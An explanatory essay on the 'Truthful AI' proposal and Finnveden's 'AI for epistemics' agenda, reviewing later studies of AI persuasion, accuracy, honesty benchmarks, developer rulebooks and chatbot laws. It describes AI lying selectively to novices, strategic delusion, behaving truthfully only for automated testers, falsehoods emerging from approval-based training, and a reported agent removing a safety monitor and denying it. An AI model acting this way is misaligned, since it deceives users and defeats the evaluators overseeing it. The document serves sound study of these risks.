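# Truthful AI and AI for epistemics: the proposals of Owain Evans, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues

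## Why the authors expected AI to deceive on behalf of those who run it

Truthful AI and "AI for epistemics" are related proposals about how artificial intelligence will affect public knowledge. The first is to hold AI systems that talk to people to a stricter standard of truth than people hold each other to. The second is for developers to deliberately build AI that helps people reason. In this literature, "epistemics" means how people and societies form beliefs, and how well those processes track the truth.

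Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the case for the stricter standard. Its eight authors included Owain Evans, Lukas Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt. All of them were at the University of Oxford except William Saunders, who was at OpenAI. The paper names no intended reader, though its closing pages ask engineers to build more truthful systems and ask others to try out institutions that could judge them. (Evans's later research group, also called Truthful AI, mostly studies other questions, such as how training a model on one narrow bad habit can spoil its behaviour elsewhere.)

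Finnveden returned to the subject in 2024 with two texts on the website of Forethought, a research organisation. *Project ideas*, dated 3 January, lists projects that readers might take up and labels them by whether they call for machine learning, governance, forecasting or survey work. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, dated 23 August, is a longer personal essay on which of this work matters and why.

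All three texts raise concerns about AI that serves its principal at the expense of the truth. The principal is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and may set its objectives.

### Lies, truthfulness and honesty

The 2021 paper distinguishes three properties that people conflate in ordinary speech. In each formula, S stands for any statement, ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies".

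| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)) | Whatever the system states is true |
| Undeluded | ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S)) | Whatever the system believes is true |
| Honest | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)) | Whatever the system states, it believes |

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since its statements match its beliefs and its beliefs match the world. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system that mistakes a passing bird for a plane and says "plane" is honest but still misinforms its listener. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so the authors add that developers must also aim for usefulness.

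Any system that says a lot will sometimes be wrong, so the authors define "truthful AI" loosely, as a system that rarely states falsehoods. It especially avoids negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the time could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The authors define "honest AI" strictly, because they think complete honesty may be achievable.

Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They drop two conditions normally required for a human lie, that the speaker disbelieves the statement and means to deceive. They do so because nobody could say whether a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had beliefs, and because the harm to the listener doesn't depend on the answer. In a footnote, they propose a test that involves imagining many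 slightly different worlds and seeing what the statement varies with. Suppose an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that the policy excludes an expensive treatment. The chatbot lied if it would have said the same thing whatever the policy covered, and something different only if the insurer's interests had been different.

### How the threat works

GPT-3 stated falsehoods all the time, but the authors thought this did little harm because most people knew not to rely on it and its errors served no particular end. They worried about how AI systems select what to say. A system can choose from an enormous range of coherent statements, and its training and instructions determine which ones it favours. A sales system will favour statements likely to lead to a sale. If truth plays no part in the choice, a more capable system will be better at finding falsehoods that serve its purpose.

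Deception becomes a more serious risk when AI can hold conversations. Until now, anyone addressing millions of people, as in an article, had to give them all the same words. Conversational AI could let a small group start millions of conversations, each adapted to its listener. The system could also lie selectively, giving true answers to people who know a topic well and false ones to those who know it least, so that the people able to expose the falsehood never hear it.

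Anyone who wants to deceive on a large scale today needs helpers, any of whom may blow the whistle. Evans and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons lies are hard to buy. An operator with a platform, a model and money for computing needs no such helpers. Existing law may not replace this deterrent, since many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, and an operator can plausibly call the machine's falsehood an accident. The authors did not expect customers to solve the problem either. They found it plausible that people in many countries would think it foolish to buy a system that refuses to lie for its owner.

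An expert could catch the selective lie by posing as a novice. The paper suggests watchdogs that would probe deployed systems for falsehoods, but somebody has to set them up.

Finnveden's January list describes a broader threat, starting with superhuman persuasion. An AI system that talks to people all over the world and trains on the results could get far more practice at persuasion than any human has had. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what the system's controllers want them to believe.

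The other two dangers can arise without anyone lying. People will probably use AI assistants to filter what they read, partly to protect themselves from manipulation. Some will ask the assistant to shield them from views they now find reprehensible, and some of those views may be correct. Communities may press their members to do the same. Finnveden fears that such people could permanently lose the ability to change their minds.

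The last danger is that AI could weaken people's incentive to hold accurate beliefs. So far, groups that wanted influence have needed reasonably accurate beliefs about the world to get it. Once AI makes the decisions, people could believe almost anything without losing power. Finnveden is unsure how much this pressure has mattered in the past, but finds it hard to rule out. The August essay repeats the point, but also offers the hope that easy delegation to AI could spread good reasoning more evenly. This danger has the least evidence behind it of the three, and it's hard to see what experiment would provide any soon.

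### Why ordinary training would produce falsehoods

None of this requires malicious intent. The 2021 paper argues that the two standard ways of training a language model would both produce falsehoods unless developers took steps to prevent them.

Developers train a language model to imitate people by predicting the next word in vast quantities of human text, which contains human mistakes. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. It also said that people use 10% of their brains. The authors took these examples from TruthfulQA, a 2021 collection of several hundred questions that Evans had built with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton to catch such errors. GPT-3 also made mistakes in arithmetic, but the authors attributed those to poor imitation, which a bigger model would probably correct. They argued that size alone would not remove the misconceptions,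 because a bigger model would imitate human text better, including its mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the largest models of the day did tend to be the least truthful. The authors called their argument speculative.

This half of the prediction fits today's models less well. Developers no longer release models trained only to imitate web text as finished products. They train them further on human ratings, which is close to a remedy the paper had proposed. Size now seems to help as well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that among models with identical conversational training, the larger ones made reliably more accurate claims. Those were claims in political arguments, though, whereas TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions. The pattern also did not hold among the leading companies' own models. In one experiment,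 checkers rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same as for a far smaller model. How a developer trains a model after the imitation stage appears to matter more than the model's size.

The second argument applies to that later stage. In reinforcement learning, the system produces some text, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scores well. The score might be a click on a headline, a sale or a political donation. If some falsehoods get clicks, training will favour them, even though the principal may never have thought about falsehoods. The system may barely represent the difference between true and false, since it only needs to generate plausible statements and learn which kinds score well. Evans and colleagues describe this as the blind leading the blind. They expected principals to notice eventually, but to have little reason to fix a system that was making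 money. The underlying reason, according to Finnveden's August essay, is that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

### Training models to win audiences

In 2021 no experiment had tested this argument. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, have since built a training loop very like the one it describes. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people from written personas, giving each person's thoughts and favourite version, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's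 thoughts. The researchers did not reward falsehood, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

GPT-4o then compared the models' output on new items with the source material. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
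| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social-media posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social-media posts. On the same task, Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer falsehoods after training. The rates are low throughout, and the inventions could be small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product page named no such material, and one post gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. It isn't always clear that the falsehoods helped the models win. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by about 40% in relative terms, while its win rate against the untrained model stayed close to 50%.

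El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, whose members they described by age, sex, education and income. Misleading sales pitches increased again, by 18% on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal carries over to humans. But humans might not reward the false pitches in particular, since they can look things up and simulated customers can't. These results are decent evidence that rewarding approval can produce falsehoods nobody asked for, but rather weak evidence that it usually will.

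### What persuasion does to accuracy

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model with web search, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy.

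It rated 81% of them accurate, which is better than a reader of the 2021 paper might fear. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told the model to supply facts and evidence. It raised persuasion by 27% over a bare instruction to be persuasive. With that prompt, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would shift the listener most, and sent that reply. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

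This looks like the predicted mechanism, except that the falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness instead rose with the number of checkable claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Many of these falsehoods barely count as lies under the 2021 definition, because nothing selected them for being false and useful. A standard that ignores motive would still catch many of them, which is one advantage of the standard the authors eventually chose, based on negligent falsehoods.

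The same experiments also count against the 2021 concern about AI tailoring its manipulation to each listener, at least for the models tested. Giving the models information about the individual listener added less than half a percentage point of persuasion on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The worry that AI would lie only to the ignorant, to avoid getting caught, remains open because these studies did not test it.

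Finnveden's forecast of superhuman persuasion has held up better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage seems to come from writing more text. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer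 detectable.

Accuracy made little difference to how much a persuader shifted listeners' opinions. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims a persuader made predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who train, prompt and oversee the AI than on the audience.

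## The 2021 case for holding AI to a higher standard of truth than people

If listeners don't notice falsehoods, something else has to discourage speakers from telling them. For people, the main deterrents are the law, social disapproval and the difficulty of hiring others to lie. Evans and colleagues argue that all three are weaker when the speaker is an AI system, and that a stricter rule would also be less burdensome to apply to AI than to people.

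Laws against falsehood often require proof of intent and harm. Intent is hard to attribute to a machine, and harm is hard to prove because someone has to trace what the listener did next. A patient who is wrongly told that her insurance excludes a treatment may never find out that she lost anything. *Truthful AI* therefore proposes judging what a system said, regardless of the consequences.

Social sanctions also work less well on AI systems. A person caught lying loses friends and reputation, but an AI system may not care about its reputation or run for long enough to build one. People can blame the system's principal instead, if they know who that is and can tell whether the principal wanted the falsehood.

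People would find it very hard to avoid every negligent falsehood. They would have to give up white lies, unflagged jokes and any claim that experts think is probably wrong. AI might eventually manage this, and developers might even build systems that cannot lie even when their principal orders them to. AI systems are also easier to check, because a certifier can test them before release and an operator can record everything they say. Doing the same to people would take constant surveillance.

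"Truthful AI" adds that a badly run standard for AI would do limited damage, because people would still be free to say what AI could not. But the paper also expects that AI may one day produce most of the world's meaningful communication. Restricting AI speech would then restrict much of what people hear, so people's own freedom to speak would be a weaker safeguard.

### Why honesty alone would not be enough

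A standard could instead require honesty, so that no one would have to settle what is true. Evans, Finnveden and colleagues think an honesty standard would fail if used alone.

It is already hard to tell what an AI system believes, and an honesty rule would give unscrupulous developers a reason to build systems whose beliefs nobody could determine. Certifiers could refuse to approve such systems, but few developers might seek certification if this requirement made it expensive.

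Blame can also be hard to assign when many systems work together. Suppose a company's spokesperson tells the public something she believes but her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, although she hasn't. Future AI services may consist of many systems feeding into each other, and such a service could state a falsehood without any identifiable part contradicting its own beliefs. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built most of the service would be responsible if the service as a whole could clearly have avoided the error.

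An honesty check would miss what the paper calls strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for stating a useful falsehood and penalises it for contradicting its beliefs, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer might even induce the delusion deliberately, and switch it on only when the system talks to customers. A truthfulness check would catch the falsehood because it compares the system's statements with the world, not with its beliefs.

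Evans and colleagues still want certifiers to test for honesty where they can. If a system's statements always match its beliefs, its occasional falsehoods are less likely to be ones chosen to do damage. Their standard also doesn't stop a system from misleading people by choosing which true things to mention. They would like AI to avoid that too, but consider the idea too vague to enforce fairly.

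### The negligence test

Nobody knows everything that is true, and some false statements were reasonable when someone made them, which is why the standard covers only negligent falsehoods. In the paper's more quantitative version, the test for them runs as follows:

1. Evaluators interpret the statement. They split it into separate claims, and where a claim is ambiguous they weight each reading by how likely a listener is to take it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height and false of volume, so its score would be a weighted sum of the two.
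2. Evaluators score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that it is true. They use everything anyone knows, including facts that came to light later.
3. A group of benchmark AI systems, which developers have trained to approximate the evaluators' scores, rates the same claim. Limits on their resources keep the comparison fair.
4. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the claim is a negligent falsehood.

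The paper mentions an AI system that sells hats and says they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, a small part of the ultraviolet that reaches the ground. To use invented scores, suppose the threshold is 0.3, the evaluators give the claim 0.1 and the benchmark systems give it 0.2. Both scores are below the threshold, so the claim is negligent. If the benchmark systems had instead given it 0.6, perhaps because every published description of the fabric was wrong, the claim would be just as false, but the system would not be to blame, because AI systems at the time had no good way to spot the error. The seller might still be to blame if it had laboratory results that it should have shared with its own system.

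Neither the system's motive nor its ability affects whether a false statement violates the standard. If limited ability were an excuse, companies would have a reason to deploy systems that seemed less capable.

"Truthful AI" uses the hat seller to illustrate a simpler version of the test, without scores. Evaluators would compare its claim with what other AI systems say about the same hats. The claim is negligent if almost all of them would be significantly more truthful, even if only by saying "I don't know". The comparison fails if every hat-selling AI has the same incentive to exaggerate. Benchmark systems with nothing to sell avoid that problem, though evaluators may find it harder to score statements consistently than to compare them.

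Evaluators have a lot of discretion in how they interpret a statement. When Evans and colleagues posted a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter compared two ratings by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The site rated Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot false. It rated Joe Biden's claim that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" half true. The commenter complained that PolitiFact had read one sweeping claim strictly and the other loosely. Someone replied that penalties should be graded, with a heavier one for Trump because "whatsoever" stresses that the claim is meant literally. A further comment objected that "cannot" is just as absolute. These people were all trying to be fair and still couldn't agree on how to read a short sentence, so I expect scoring rules to narrow evaluators' discretion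 but not remove it.

On questions with no agreed answer, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence and allow almost any claim that comes with proper caveats. A system could even report that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They accept that this might fill every answer with caveats that people learn to ignore, but they expect users to find the caveats irritating and choose systems that add fewer.

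The procedure also needs evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Groups of human experts could manage this on almost every subject in 2021, but Evans and his colleagues expected that to end. Once an AI system knows more than its evaluators, they must either penalise claims they can't check, which loses the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims, which leaves the system free to lie. Trusted AI systems could perhaps evaluate untrusted ones, but the paper treats this as an unsolved research problem.

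### Scoring a whole system

To judge an entire system, evaluators could average the accuracy of its claims. The trouble is that a pile of half-truths can then count for more than a serious lie. The authors suggest correcting for this by scoring the badness of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher value of a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. Compare ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, with one outright lie, which has an accuracy of 0:

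| | Ten half-truths | One outright lie |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 |
| a = 4 | 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625 | 1 |

The lie is the worse offence when *a* is above about 3.3. The paper doesn't recommend a value for *a*, and choosing one means deciding how many half-truths are as bad as a lie.

Evaluators could also check calibration. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the statements to which it gives a 90% probability are true. But a system that gives 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one is perfectly calibrated, even though it has slightly understated the probability of the nine truths and badly misled people about the falsehood. It may have chosen that falsehood because it was the most useful one to lie about.

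### Truthfulness amplification

Evans and colleagues want the standard to focus on blatant falsehoods, which leaves room for subtler deception. To address this, they propose that users ask follow-up questions, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects a slanted answer could ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading. A system that slanted its first answer without saying anything false must then admit the slant, look suspicious by refusing to answer, or state a falsehood that an evaluator can catch.

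Evaluators can catch a false answer to a follow-up question only if the question has a clear answer. The paper describes a hypothetical firm called the AI Auditors, which would publish judgements on whether conversations were misleading. Once the firm had a long public record, a system's claim about how the firm would judge the present conversation could be clearly right or wrong.

Users could also ask follow-up questions to catch innocent mistakes. Someone who needs precise medical information could ask about the same point in several ways and check whether the answers agree. This helps only to the extent that the system's errors are independent.

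Asking a system whether it has misled someone doesn't work if the system lies to protect an earlier lie. *Truthful AI* suggests that certifiers test for this with an automated questioner that presses a system after each falsehood. The worry is practical, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Users also need a reason to ask, and they may not think to if they don't notice that a system is misleading them.

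### Certification and adjudication

The paper divides the judging between certifiers, who would evaluate a system before its release, and adjudicators, who would rule on its statements afterwards.

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Full access to the system, a way to assess it as a whole, and proof that the developer released the same system | Records of what the system said and in what context, fast evaluation, and power to punish violations |
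| Weaknesses | May block new designs that certifiers can't evaluate; someone could abuse it to demand "brainwashed" systems | May discourage original ideas; a captured body could censor individual claims |

If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand exchanges, certifiers need thousands of test conversations to measure the rate, and will probably have to automate them. The system might then be truthful with the automated testers and lie to people. A developer could arrange this on purpose, which *Truthful AI* compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Adjudicators see real conversations, so they can catch what certifiers miss, but only if someone reports the statement or searches the records. To keep costs down, software could screen suspicious statements and pass the hardest cases to panels of experts or juries. The paper leans towards combining the two kinds of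 body.

Either could serve an optional or a mandatory standard. Under an optional standard, developers would apply for a certificate to show users, and could lose it if their systems later misbehaved. This relies on customers wanting truthful AI, which is a weak foundation given the authors' doubts about customers. A mandatory standard would cover every system in a domain such as an app store, AI sales in the travel industry or a whole country, with licensed exceptions for research. Users wouldn't have to look for certificates, but a mistake in the rules would affect everyone in the domain. The authors don't choose between the two and call for small experiments first.

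### White lies, secrets and cost

Some falsehoods are useful. Fiction and simplified lessons for children are easy to reconcile with a high standard of truth, because a system can say at the start that they aren't literally true and they still work. White lies and cover stories are harder to reconcile with it, because they only work if the listener believes them.

*Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems protect secrets by consistently refusing to discuss them. If an AI assistant never discusses its owner's private life with strangers, a refusal reveals nothing. The paper also suggests norms or laws against asking certain questions, and a few tightly controlled exceptions in which AI could lie, such as undercover police work under a court order. Systems should then be truthful about the circumstances in which they might lie.

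Refusal works less well for white lies. If a system praises good haircuts but declines to discuss bad ones, its refusal reveals its opinion. It would have to stay silent about all haircuts, be tactfully truthful or rely on an exception, and an exception for kindness would be much harder to enforce than one for undercover officers. Losing white lies seems bearable, though, and people might come to value praise from a system that doesn't flatter.

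Evans, Finnveden and colleagues also concede that a truthfulness standard could make the remaining falsehoods more dangerous, because people who trust AI will take bigger risks based on what it says. They reply that the benefit of avoiding many small harms could outweigh a few large ones, and that people should still verify high-stakes answers.

They argue that the cost of the standard should be compared with the cost of other ways of avoiding deception. If people had to check every important statement themselves, the cost would grow with the number of statements. Regulators could start with an easy standard and raise it as AI improves, so that the cost of compliance rarely keeps useful systems off the market. Where falsehoods would be very harmful and AI can't yet avoid them, they would accept a standard that keeps AI out. They suggest that the benefits might reach tens of billions of dollars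 a year by 2030, but they reach this figure by assuming that truthfulness would add a small fraction to the total economic value that consultants forecast for AI. This is a guess about the scale of the benefits, so it gives their argument little support.

### What developers and outside testers do now

The largest developers have since published their own honesty rules. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to mislead anyone, whether by intentional untruths or by withholding facts that would materially change someone's understanding. The ban on misleading omissions goes further than the 2021 standard. But the rule was a default that users and developers could override. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gives that opinion as its own to a user who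 may not know about the instruction. OpenAI relied on its usage policies, which forbid some forms of intentional deception, to cover the worst cases.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. The new one makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Constantin reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

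Anthropic asks for something stricter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have. It forbids even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. By ruling out white lies, Anthropic has accepted a drawback of strict honesty that Evans and colleagues hoped in 2021 to reduce with exceptions.

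Both companies' rules mainly concern honesty, which Evans and colleagues thought was not enough by itself. Each company also writes its own rules and trains its own models to follow them, whereas the 2021 paper proposed that certifiers and adjudicators check the results against a shared standard.

Researchers have made more progress on measuring honesty than the paper might have led readers to expect. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models questions neutrally, to find out what they believe, and under pressure to say something else. The benchmark counts a model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral one. A model that is sincerely wrong loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The method avoids the difficulty of reading beliefs from a system's internals,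 at least for models that answer neutral questions sincerely. It doesn't deal with strategic delusion, since a model that had come to believe a convenient falsehood would give the same answer both times and pass.

Independent accuracy tests come closer to the 2021 standard because they check statements against the facts. In a study published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem, such as a factual error or poor sourcing, in 45% of the answers. The study did not test for negligence. That would require working out whether AI systems of the time could have recognised each error, and comparing the assistants' answers to the same question would be a start. The broadcasters could publish their results but could not withdraw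 a certificate or impose a penalty.

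## Finnveden's 2024 case for building AI that helps people reason

Finnveden's two texts of 2024 are mainly about helping people answer hard questions. A truthfulness standard doesn't do this, though it can discourage AI systems from stating falsehoods. In his January list, he gives three reasons to think AI could greatly improve people's ability to find out what is true and agree on it.

People might become more certain of an AI system's motives than they can be of each other's. If they could establish that a system tries to learn the truth and reports it honestly, they could hand difficult investigations over to it. Finnveden accepts that this will sometimes require significant progress on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

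AI would also make investigation cheap. Society can already agree on an answer when the evidence is overwhelming, and Finnveden expects AI labour to produce equally strong evidence on much harder topics.

The remaining reason is that researchers can control what an AI system has seen. A historian who knows how a war ended can't forget it to test her prediction methods. Developers can withhold the answers to a set of questions from a system, try different methods on it and see which ones work. If the system keeps answering these questions correctly, that is evidence that it investigates well and reports what it finds. The evidence is weaker for questions that nobody can check, because a system might be honest only when its answers can be checked.

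### Why the work might be urgent

Finnveden worries about leaving this work until AI can do most of it, because AI may be able to create dangerous technology before it can give good advice on handling it. His main example is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against people's wishes. Very few people want that, so he attributes most of the risk to people underestimating it. In the August essay, he writes that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

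This is Finnveden's personal estimate, and he gives no starting probability or calculation. It also depends on people acting on the danger once they see it, which is doubtful when countries are racing each other. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop such a race if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more. Asking AI whether AI is safe is also somewhat circular. He replies that people may be able to trust systems at one level of ability while still worrying about more capable ones.

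Reputation is another reason to start early, because an institution needs a track record before a crisis if it wants people's trust during one. An early institution may also keep its lead over later rivals. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) points out that a mediocre or slanted tool could likewise win trust first and keep it, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought still favours an early start, since some tool will get the advantage anyway.

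Finnveden's last argument for urgency is that people with opposing views on controversial questions might agree now to give weight to an AI-based method's answers, because nobody yet knows what those answers will be on many of the questions. Once people know the answers, those who dislike them have a reason to call the method unreliable.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes resisting an unwelcome answer himself in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he had praised the same systems earlier in the article. His reaction supports Finnveden's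 view that people resist unwelcome answers, and it also suggests that they may do so even when they trusted the method beforehand.

### Institutions and verifiable training

Finnveden would like somebody to found a research organisation that uses the best available AI to review the evidence on many subjects. His model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research in enough detail for critics to check it.

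He also proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget office. An AI agency could similarly reduce a government's reliance on AI companies' advisers and on partisan systems built inside the executive branch. Finnveden says he knows the CBO mainly from its Wikipedia page and a survey of economists, in which more than 30 agreed that its forecasts had been credible and none disagreed.

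Neither institution would be much use if outsiders couldn't tell whether to trust its AI. Finnveden suggests that a system could attach a long justification to each answer. If the justification were solid enough, the system's reasons for writing it would matter less. Developers could also describe their training in enough detail for others to look for sources of bias. But the training data is valuable, and there is too much of it to read. A short written constitution, like the one Anthropic uses, makes part of the process easier to explain, but outsiders still need auditors or whistleblowers to confirm that the company followed it.

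How much people can verify depends on their own skills. A government or opposition party with its own AI developers could repeat key experiments, while most people would have to rely on track records and endorsements. In the August essay, Finnveden therefore suggests that groups with different politics each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems agree. Agreement would be reassuring, although systems trained on the same internet text could share its mistakes.

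### Laws on persuasion

Finnveden says he isn't sure what a law against AI persuasion should look like, but he offers two fairly definite rules. The first would forbid anyone from paying a company to make its chatbot more favourable to them. A shop could still run its own chatbot to praise its goods, but it couldn't pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT do so. The second would forbid AI systems from systematically making directly contradictory statements to different audiences.

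A regulator could enforce the ban on contradictions by comparing transcripts, without deciding which version was true. This would catch a system that told experts the truth and novices something else, but a system that told everyone the same falsehood would comply with the ban.

No jurisdiction appears to have adopted either rule. The closest attempt is Representative Seth Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require AI tools to disclose sponsored content in their answers. His office cites a study in which almost all the AI models tested favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. OpenAI has voluntarily made a promise similar to Finnveden's rule. When it announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not influence the answers, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. The *People-First Chatbot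 Bill* (2026), a model law from the campaign group EPIC, addresses a related problem and would stop companies from using people's chats to target advertisements at them.

American states have passed many chatbot laws, but most have other aims. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* explains that California's 2019 law requires a bot to identify itself only if someone uses it to knowingly deceive people to make a sale or influence an election. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists newer laws in Washington and Oregon that require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It also lists a narrow truthfulness rule, a Tennessee law that bans AI from posing as a licensed mental health professional.

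Older laws may apply more broadly. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, partly for deceiving adults, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. If the states win, regulators might be able to punish some AI deception without a new statute.

### How the August essay narrows the agenda

The January list is broad, and the August essay gives more guidance on what to choose from it. Finnveden separates AI's role in doing original research from its role in answering people's questions. When AI does research, he wants little censorship of the results and openness about how the system reached them. When it answers questions, he wants independent evaluators to publish reports on its truthfulness.

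Some of the tests he suggests go beyond the 2021 scheme for certifying systems. Evaluators could ask pairs of questions that differ only in their political or commercial implications, and see whether the system becomes evasive on one of them. They could also test people's knowledge of a subject after they have talked to the system about related topics. If people do systematically worse than they would have without talking to it, the system may be misleading them, even if everything it said was true. *Truthful AI* had described this kind of deception as too vague to enforce against.

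Finnveden also wants to improve three ratios between AI's abilities:

| Ratio | What should be high | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric persuasion | Ability to persuade people of true things | Ability to persuade people of anything |
| Understanding versus building | Usefulness for forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy | Usefulness for coding, AI research, biology and robotics |
| Aligned capabilities | Knowledge that developers can use for their goals | Knowledge that AI systems can use for their own goals |

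On asymmetric persuasion, he cites a test in which models seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods. The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which accuracy made little difference to persuasion, are less encouraging.

Finnveden favours understanding over building because he fears that new technologies will cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks the two can be separated because builders usually get quicker feedback and can rely more on precise mathematics. A commenter on *AI for epistemics*, another Forethought article, argues that AI is already improving in the wrong order, because it makes leaps in mathematics and coding but still can't reliably assess whether a paper in an unfamiliar field reaches reasonable conclusions.

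The last ratio matters because a system may contain knowledge that its developers can't extract. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop useful theories about the world, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. Finnveden therefore supports research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. For example, a system might have to break its argument into steps that people could spot-check. People could then believe well-supported claims and doubt the rest, which would also make persuasion more asymmetric.

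He also recommends avoiding work that more computing power will make obsolete or that industry will do anyway. Forecasting has since become an example. Companies build elaborate research procedures around general-purpose models to make them better forecasters. Alexander reports an estimate by the forecasting platform Metaculus that these procedures were worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Some people in the field thought that figure too low, but companies clearly have to renew this kind of advantage constantly.

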